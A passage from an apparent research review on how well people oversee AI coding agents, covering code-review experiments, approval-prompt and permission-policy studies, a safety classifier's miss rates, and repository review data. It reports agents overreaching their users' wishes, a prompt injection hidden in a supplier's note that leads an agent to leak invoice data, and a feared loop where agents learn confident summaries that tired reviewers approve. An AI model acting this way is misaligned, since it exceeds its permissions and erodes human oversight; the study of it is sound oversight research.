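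Two smaller laboratory studies did find that reviewers behaved differently depending on who they were told had written the code. Tang and colleagues told some of their 28 student participants that a language model had written the code they were checking and repairing. Those students put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better on some measures. Huang and colleagues gave 37 students changes labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted machine-labelled changes slightly less often, but the machine was an automated repair tool from before the era of large language models. The lower acceptance rate also doesn't show that the students detected more flaws, since they may have been stricter with good and bad changes alike.

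Labels test only the effect of what reviewers believe about the author. AI-written code may also be harder to check for other reasons, such as its polish. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 developers as they worked with AI coding assistants, without planting any flaws. Only two caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One saw at once that the AI's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, which let anyone change anyone else's account. The other asked the AI about further security concerns, and it raised one the developer had not thought of. The remaining 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still contained vulnerabilities.

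The sessions had different flaws, so two out of 14 can't be compared with the detection rates of 3% and 21% above. The developers were also checking code they had just requested rather than reviewing a stranger's pull request. Still, most of them behaved like the uninstructed reviewers in the planted-flaw experiments.

### Reviewing with AI help

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) had 29 developers review code either on their own or starting from a review written by ChatGPT. With the AI review, they found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites the result as a warning against trusting such reviews too much. It adds that the AI reviews redirected the developers' attention, saved them no time and did not make them more confident.

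This seems to conflict with the finding by Spadini's team that an existing comment does no harm. But they tested a comment that pointed out a real bug, while an AI review can contain a long list of comments, many of them trivial. A reviewer who works through the list has less attention left for problems not on it.

The result is a poor guide to the tools of 2026. AI reviewers have improved a great deal since 2024, and one that finds serious flaws should help people more than one that finds trivial ones. The sample of 29 developers was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit for serious flaws. A new experiment would need to plant severe flaws that current tools miss, because people still have to find those themselves. It would also need to test whether people search less carefully after an AI has reviewed the change.

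More recent work on AI-assisted review does not always measure how many flaws reviewers find. For *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar Sweden tried two tools in their daily work. One wrote a review before the developer started, and the other answered questions on request. The developers generally preferred the first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the pull request was. This preference can help in designing a tool that people will use, but it does not show that the developers caught more flaws with that tool, and most participants in the file-order experiment were wrong about what had affected their own reviews.

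### How far the results apply to a real gate

Reviewers probably caught a larger share of flaws in these experiments than they would in daily work. They knew that researchers would read their reviews. Every change contained at least one flaw, whereas most changes in a real project are harmless, and people may be worse at spotting something they rarely see. The researchers also left out the least careful reviewers. In the 2021 security experiment, Braz and colleagues required at least one written remark, and Fregnan and colleagues excluded anyone who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. These rules removed the reviews most like a quick silent approval, so detection could be much lower in a project where many approvals are silent.

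Nobody had a queue of other changes waiting either. The 2022 experiment offers a hint of how time pressure might affect reviewers. Participants who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password in the log, and those who had longer interruptions were less likely to, even after Braz and colleagues allowed for experience and security knowledge. Neither time nor interruptions had a clear effect on finding MD5, which people tend to recognise at once or not at all. The researchers did not assign review times, so more careful people may simply have taken longer. If time does matter, a busy queue would most reduce detection of flaws that require careful reading.

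Other features of the experiments could make detection look worse than it is in real projects. Participants were reviewing unfamiliar code that no real users depended on, and Braz and colleagues acknowledge that people are more attentive when the stakes are higher. A maintainer who has worked on a project for years knows which parts are fragile, and can run the code or question the author. Real gates also have automated tests and security scanners, which might catch some of the planted flaws. The differences between conditions are therefore probably a better guide to real projects than the percentages. In most projects, reviewers probably do find more security flaws when told to look for them, even if the gain is smaller than in the experiment.

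The two security experiments also tested only flaws that reviewers could find in the code they were shown. The researchers wrote self-contained changes so that no reviewer would benefit from knowing the project. This made the comparison fair but excluded conflicts with code outside the diff, which reviewers may detect even less often.

Both security experiments counted the reviewers who reported the planted flaw, not those who would have blocked the change. A reviewer might report a flaw and approve the change anyway, or reject it for an unrelated reason. The results also leave out false alarms. Reviewers who are told to look for security problems may object to harmless code more often.

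None of these experiments measured drift, in which changes that are each acceptable alone gradually make the code worse. In the planted-flaw experiments, each participant reviewed one change, and the researchers could mark the faulty lines in advance. That method doesn't work for drift because there is no faulty line to mark. Researchers would have to give reviewers a long series of individually acceptable changes to the same code and record how far it had deteriorated before anyone objected.

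## Experiments on how often people stop an agent's harmful action

A code reviewer judges work that an agent has already finished. While the agent is still working, its user may also see approval prompts. In each prompt, the user can allow or deny one action the agent is about to take, such as running a command, deleting a file or sending an email. If the user allows the action, the agent takes it immediately.

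### How approving an action differs from reviewing a change

A coding agent can carry out hundreds of file operations and commands in a single session, according to Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The software that runs the agent may prompt the user to approve many of them, while a pull request often needs only one or two approvals.

The user also sees less context. A diff shows every changed line, whereas a prompt usually shows only the next command, which may reveal little about its effects. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

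Sometimes even the full details of the action would not help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file. As with drift, each step looks acceptable when judged alone.

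Users decide quickly because the agent waits for an answer. In two experiments described below, people took about 8 seconds and about 16 seconds, respectively, to answer an ordinary prompt. In the file-order experiment on code review, participants spent several minutes on a single file.

A project can also choose a code reviewer who has no stake in the change. The user of an agent, however, has to oversee it while trying to get their own task done, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. An agent can also make mistakes that are harder to undo than a bad merge, which a maintainer can revert. For example, nobody can take back a leaked password.

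*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners about these decisions and a survey of another 115. Practitioners mostly understood agents through what they could observe, such as outputs, changes and logs, and were less sure what else the agents were doing. They said their decisions depended on the action's risk and scope and whether it fitted the task, and that how closely they looked depended on trust and time pressure. These are self-reports, so they don't measure how often people stop harmful actions.

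Incident reports show how approval fails, but they also can't show how many incidents prompts prevent, because people rarely report a prompt that worked. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision.

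### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

The largest of these experiments comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, a coding agent whose "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with a classifier that automatically allows or blocks each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the experiment as part of the case for making this mode the default on several paid plans in August.

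A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew that they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands.

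| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic gives the totals for refused and blocked commands and the two counts where testers and the classifier disagreed. The other figures follow by subtraction. The testers would have added little to the classifier. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The 5% is based on just six refusals, so the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

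Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop among testers is consistent with approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many approval requests, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say how it chose when the command would appear. If the timing was not random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

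The 13.6% could be too low for developers protecting their own files, since the testers had nothing to lose. It also measures ordinary behaviour, and people might do better if warned to watch for dangerous commands. No group received such a warning, but a similar instruction helped code reviewers a great deal in one of the planted-flaw experiments. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones should be harder to catch.

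### The classifier's false alarms

A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100% in this experiment, so the results need a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic doesn't give for either the testers or the classifier. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, reports a separate evaluation on 10,000 real actions from employees' use of Claude Code, in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions.

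The same evaluation found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, asking an agent to clean up a pull request does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

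The classifier works in two stages. The fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one blocks. Adding it cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Because harmful actions are rare, most blocks could still be mistaken. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the classifier would correctly block about 8 actions in 10,000 and wrongly block about 40. A wrong block usually causes little disruption, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic has changed the classifier since the earlier evaluation, so its current rates may differ.

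Evidence from real use supports auto mode less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. Both of Anthropic's posts still recommend human review for high-stakes infrastructure changes.

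Auto mode may also add work at later review gates. Anthropic says its business customers who adopted the mode produce about 25% more pull requests. If so, people spend less time approving actions but have more finished changes to review.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic also cites usage data to argue that people approve by habit. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts according to the earlier post, and 97% according to the August one. But a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are paying attention. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful action, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. At a 97% approval rate, users refuse 300 of every 10,000 prompts, and those 300 could include all ten harmful actions or none.

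The rise from 93% to 97% is ambiguous for the same reason. Users may have become less attentive, or agents may have started asking to take fewer bad actions. The mix of users and prompts may also have changed.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, which suggests that they read them. But a user can reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, and has much less reason to refuse a routine command. The gap between 39% for plans and 3% for prompts therefore doesn't measure how much less carefully people read prompts.

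Other usage data show more directly that people avoid prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off. Some of these users may be working in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage. How carefully the others read prompts hardly matters, because they don't see them.

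### Showing what an action would complete

Better prompts might help people who do read them. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers from social media, 20 for each of four prompt designs. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions in all. Some unsafe requests were visibly wrong, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. Others broke the user's rules only in combination with earlier steps, as in the invoice example.

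| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

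The last design placed a statement of the overall effect above the buttons and linked it to the supporting records. In the invoice example, reviewers would read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The design did not label the action a violation.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts around the consequence was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals, an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment. The 95% interval ran from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the experiment doesn't establish that this design is better than a log. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design.

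The better prompts also took longer to read. At the median times, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence statement. People also refused more harmless requests, 14.2% compared with 8.3%. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe and the 14.2% rate held, a user would refuse about 142 harmless requests for every unsafe one that came up.

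Some of this work can be automated. Hossain and colleagues also used the monitoring software from the last design to block actions without asking anyone. With one AI model, the number of attacks that ended in an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. But the software needs a complete record of the agent's actions. When part of the record was missing, it blocked so many uncertain actions that only 76.7% of harmless tasks were completed.

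### Writing the rules in advance

Letting people decide beforehand what an agent may do can also reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

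One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | AI model decides what to ask | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
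| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules blocked harmful actions least often. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve each action. It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the AI model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

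The rules offered little protection because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision until the agent requested approval. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private data, "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions without interfering with any of the day's tasks, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

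In the third group, users saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask". The approval figures therefore leave out people who had chosen "never", so writing a rule did not necessarily make people approve more. Yan also defined overreach as anything the task did not require, and some participants may have been happy with the extra help. All 31 people in the third group who were asked to let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight approved it. Reading private messages is a clearer intrusion, and 17 of 23 people approved that too.

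The second group's results show that sending people only the suspicious cases can let problems through even when the gate detects all of them. The AI model referred all seven overreaching actions to users, who approved 46% of them.

All three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the one that blocked the least. Yan therefore warns against treating a feeling of control as evidence of protection.

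### Rare harms and trust in automation

The three experiments differed greatly in how often harmful requests appeared.

| Experiment | Harmful requests each person saw | Share stopped with ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in a whole coding session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |

People tend to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) by having people look for tools among other objects, a task similar to checking luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up the search sooner.

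The low figure in Anthropic's experiment fits this pattern, but rarity probably explains only part of it. In the visual search experiment, people still found 70% of the rarest targets. Anthropic's testers were also busy with a coding task, while participants in the other two experiments had little to do except judge requests. Yan's results don't fit the pattern well. Overreach made up seven of the ten prompts in the second group and seven of the 18 in the first, yet people stopped no more of it in the second group.

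Harmful requests are probably much rarer in real use than in Yan's or Hossain's experiments, so people would probably stop a smaller share of them than those experiments suggest. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future studies vary how common unsafe requests are.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, could further reduce how often people stop harmful actions. *Automation Bias*, a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, pooled studies of software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% compared with no advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The most experienced radiologists assessed 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion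 was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

An approval prompt is also a kind of suggestion, because the agent has already chosen the action and asks only for agreement. None of the three agent experiments isolated the effect of this suggestion. Researchers could do so by showing two groups the same command and telling only one group that an agent had proposed it.

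### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems get worse the more people rely on agents. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users who oversee agents likewise stop doing the work themselves, lose track of what the agent is doing and gradually lose the skill to judge it.

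Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the training could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, because tired users approve anything that sounds confident. Users would then check even less. They present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed it in a deployed agent.

The evidence is better for short-term fatigue than for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's figures suggest that attention falls within a session, and *Habituation at the Gate* found that reviewers approved more agent changes as they gained experience. Neither shows that people became less able to recognise a bad action. For evidence of such a decline, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research in other settings, such as studies of students using chatbots and people writing essays with AI help.

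One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine assess the results it returns, while people using an agent are asked to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Adapting might be harder for these reasons, but only studies that follow the same users for months could show whether people adapt.

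Mitchell and colleagues did not test their proposed remedies, and the existing evidence for them is uneven. Some remedies deliberately require more effort from users, such as recording their own view before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. This could be a serious obstacle, since many Claude Code users already avoid ordinary prompts.

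Other proposals reduce the number of decisions people have to make. One is to require approval only for actions that need human judgement. This resembles Yan's rules, which gave weaker protection when people mostly chose "ask". Automated checks did better in both Anthropic's and Hossain's tests. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting an agent finish a unit of work and then showing all its changes together. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does this by holding changes back until the user accepts them. It needed an average of 0.4 user responses per routine task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. But a program gave those responses, so the test does not show whether people would catch more harm in the final review. People may also not want to wait until the end. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues with 48 participants, who preferred checks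 during a task to a single check at the end.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors among an agent's requests. Anthropic's experiment in effect did this, and it showed that the method can reveal a serious problem. Planting errors may also help people stay alert by showing them harmful requests more often, but none of the agent experiments tested this. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

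Some aviation research supports breaks and rotation. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which participants who took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes later caught more of the automation's failures than those who never took over. Developers could similarly do some tasks without an agent, although a method that worked for ten minutes in a simulator may not preserve programming skill over years.

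The final group of remedies concerns who oversees the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing someone who has the necessary expertise and does not benefit from approving the agent's work, and removing targets that reward volume. A company can assign such a person to review its riskiest actions, but someone working alone with an agent has to answer the prompt themselves, even though they want the task finished.

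## Company and repository records of review under rising volume

The experiments described so far were short, and researchers chose the harms in them. Company and repository records cover months or years of ordinary work, so they can show how review shifts as agents submit more changes. They can't show what share of harmful changes reviewers catch.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record comes from the company whose review coverage fell from 89% to 68%, a mid-sized business-software firm with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use. A study by He et al. analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers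 and 196,212 pull requests. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI tools, and allowed for changes among coworkers over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

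By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. Most of the study covers employees working with AI tools, because the company introduced its own agents only near the end. Reviewers there could usually question a colleague about a change, but an open-source maintainer reviewing work from a stranger's agent may not have anyone to ask.

Across the company, pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share with a substantive human review fell from about 39% to about 21%. The table below applies these shares to 1,000 pull requests before the surge and 3,100 after it. The second and third rows follow by subtraction.

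| | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 390 | 650 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 47% | 500 | 1,460 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 110 | 990 |
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 3,100 |

People commented on more pull requests, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, and the number of pull requests commented on per reviewer rose only about 11%. This fits the monthly records, in which the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers may have had time for a limited number of careful reviews and approved the rest quickly. Or an AI reviewer may often have made the obvious comments already, leaving the person with nothing to add. The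 records can't distinguish between these explanations.

Waiting times changed much as the queue model would predict. At the peak in 2025, one in ten merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from the first piece of work to the merge. This figure then fell because more pull requests skipped the queue for substantive human review, not because people reviewed faster. Late in the study, the company began sending some through AI review and automatic approval. Among pull requests that did receive a substantive human review, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026.

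AI-written work also took longer to review. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal was set, the AI-labelled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. They were about as likely as the others to get a human review and went through no more rounds of changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The results may differ because He and colleagues compared work by the same people.

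### What flat merge and revert rates can show

The company's merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. They reason that if hurried or automated review had let through many more faults, developers would have had to undo or repair more of the merged work.

They also looked directly for repairs. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other work was merged. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which faulty code would not explain. These authors therefore seem to have been busier in general, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

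He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they do not claim that it stayed the same. This is a fair reading, because a large number of obviously broken changes would probably have shown up in these figures, while a slower or less visible decline might not have.

Rates can also stay almost flat while the number of harmful changes grows. The earlier coverage calculation was based on 1% of changes being harmful and reviewers catching half of those they saw. In that calculation, the number of harmful changes getting through rose almost fourfold, from 5.6 to 20.5, but their share of all pull requests rose only from 0.56% to 0.66%. If developers later reverted half of these harmful changes, the revert rate would rise by about 0.05 percentage points.

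The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, so it can stay flat if the code gets worse and reviewers become more lenient. The revert figures count pull requests that undo earlier work, but don't show whether that work came from AI. The revert rate is also too low when volume is growing, because reverts are compared with a larger total than the one the faulty changes came from. Pull requests at this company grew by roughly 9% a month, so if a typical revert came a month after the faulty change, the rate would be about 8% too low. That could hide a small rise in faults but not a doubling.

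The search for follow-up repairs covered only fixes by the same author in the same repository within two weeks. Ordinarily, an author opened a fix within a week of 45.5% of merged pull requests, so a modest number of extra repairs would be hard to notice. Over the longer term, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold at April 2026 levels of AI use, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. Developers may have been clearing old bugs they had never had time to fix, or repairing new ones, but He and colleagues had no issue-tracker data to tell which.

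None of these measures covers service failures, undiscovered security flaws, or code that becomes harder to maintain. The stable figures have several possible explanations. Automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch. Human reviewers may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, in which case losing some of their reviews would change little. Or the harm may not have surfaced by April 2026, when the records end.

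The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI tools, with generous budgets and many new repositories. Results could be very different in a project with older code or fewer reviewers.

### AIDev and the effect of getting a review

Many researchers study public projects using a dataset called AIDev. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced it with more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *AIDev* (2026) describes a later version with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. Researchers often use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub. The data stop at 1 August 2025, so the agents and automated reviewers they cover are now more than a year old.

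Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that projects merged 71.5% of the pull requests in this subset, closed 21.6% without merging them and left 6.9% open. After accounting for which agent did the work, they found that receiving at least one review had the strongest link with merging. Pull requests were less likely to be merged if they were large or if their history was rewritten during review. Adding tests made no clear difference.

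Nachuma and Zibran read 60 pull requests, half of them merged. In all 30 merged cases, a reviewer gave specific feedback and the agent responded to it. Ten of the 30 unmerged cases failed over a disagreement about design, and seven were incomplete. Reviews might help agents fix their work, but Nachuma and Zibran acknowledge that reviewers might also spend their time on changes that already look promising, and they do not claim that reviews cause merges.

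That sample exaggerates how often feedback matters, because Nachuma and Zibran chose some of the cases on purpose. In the larger sample that Peralta and colleagues read, only 15.4% of merged pull requests had visible feedback or direct repairs. The share varied widely by agent, at 29 of 49 for Copilot and 1 of 167 for Codex.

Yet Codex had the highest merge rate in Nachuma and Zibran's data, at 82.6%, compared with 43.0% for Copilot. At least half of the decisions on its pull requests came within an hour. Some developers may have checked Codex's code before opening the pull request, which would leave no trace on GitHub, and others may have merged it without checking. In either case, review counts across agents reflect how people use each tool more than how well they examine its code.

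### Merge rates after human and automated review

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) used AIDev to compare pull requests reviewed by people with those reviewed by automated tools. From an initial 3,109 pull requests with written review comments, the main comparison kept 2,456 on which the recorded reviews neither approved the change nor requested changes. The last row below combines three of the paper's groups.

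| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewers only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Both | 999 | 63.3% | 18.6% | 18.1% |

Excluding pull requests that were still open, 56% of those with only automated comments were merged, compared with 76% of those with only human comments. These figures don't support a conclusion as strong as Chowdhury and colleagues draw, that automated reviewers cannot effectively replace people.

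One reason is that the groups may have differed from the start. A maintainer who thinks a change looks promising is more likely to comment on it, while an automated reviewer comments regardless. The 281 cases could therefore include many changes that no person found worth pursuing. They could also include some that a person approved without commenting, because Chowdhury and colleagues identified reviewers from written comments.

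Chowdhury and colleagues also suggest that unhelpful comments contributed to the lower merge rate. Using keywords and manual checks, they counted how many comments raised a substantial problem, such as a crash, a security flaw or poor performance. In 59 of the 98 closed pull requests with only automated comments, fewer than a third of the comments raised one. They did not make the same count for merged pull requests, so we don't know whether the comments on those were any better.

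Merge rates also don't indicate which reviewer detects more harmful changes. Suppose two reviewers receive the same 100 pull requests, ten of them harmful. One could accept 68, including all ten harmful ones, while the other accepts 45 and rejects all ten.

Whether a change is merged sometimes depends on who submits it. *Merged, Not Measured* describes a deletion in the open-source project crewAI that stalled at approval when it came from a bot account but went through under a human author. Across the five repositories where the paper compares agents' and people's pull requests, someone other than the author reviewed or commented on 89% of the agents' and 95% of the people's, but projects merged 41% of the agents' and 80% of the people's. Much of the gap in merge rates came from pull requests that nobody else had approved. Projects merged 61% of those by people, usually because the author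 merged them, and 12% of those by agents.

### How many agent changes no person reviewed

The best figures come from Agarwal and colleagues, who collected the pull-request histories of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%. The share for human-written pull requests stayed at about 14%, so by this measure projects ended up checking agents' work about as often as people's.

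That figure gives busy projects more weight because they merge more pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the shares within each project and averaged them over the whole period, so that every project counted equally.

| People in the review discussion | Agents' pull requests | Human-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who set the agent to work | 40.1% | 21.5% |
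| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Together, the first two rows account for 74.6% of agents' pull requests and 52.0% of human-written ones, none of which had a second person on record. The 12% figure is much lower partly because it covers only the end of the period, and partly because it counts a change as reviewed even if the only person involved was the developer using the agent. If a project relies on review for an independent opinion, the 12% figure makes its gate look stronger than it is.

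Projects seem to have chosen which changes to leave unreviewed. Among projects that merged some work without review, the unreviewed share was 69% for agents' changes to tests, 41% for reorganising code and 25% for bug fixes. For human-written work, it varied only from 8% to 14%. Skipping review of test changes is sensible if they are low-risk, but it also weakens testing as a gate, because a weakened test can let later faults through.

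Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an online index still in development, reports no human reviewer on 54.5% of 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026, with a sampling error of about six percentage points either way. The index takes at most 120 pull requests per agent, mostly from different repositories, so small projects count for far more than they do in the 12% figure. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that review collapsed between February and August.

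Review coverage of agents' work rose in those public repositories, while coverage of all work fell at He's company. One possible explanation is that the public projects began with small experiments that their owners merged freely, then applied their normal rules as agents took on more work. The company already reviewed nearly everything, and its volume of changes grew beyond what its reviewers could handle. Neither record tests this explanation, but it suggests that a rise in coverage at one stage of adoption may not last as volume grows.

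### Faster decisions in 207 projects

More automated review could still be an improvement if it helped people make better decisions. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 public projects between May 2022 and February 2026. They divided each project's history into a period before generative AI reviewers, one with language-model reviewers that comment on a change, and one with agents that can also explore the project and run tools. Every project had more than 400 reviewed pull requests in each period.

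Review time here means days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand lines changed. In the 46% of projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, it fell from 8.5 in the first period to 6.0 in the last. In the 32% that moved quickly to agent reviewers, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. It did not change significantly in the remaining 22%, which had adopted language-model reviewers early and heavily.

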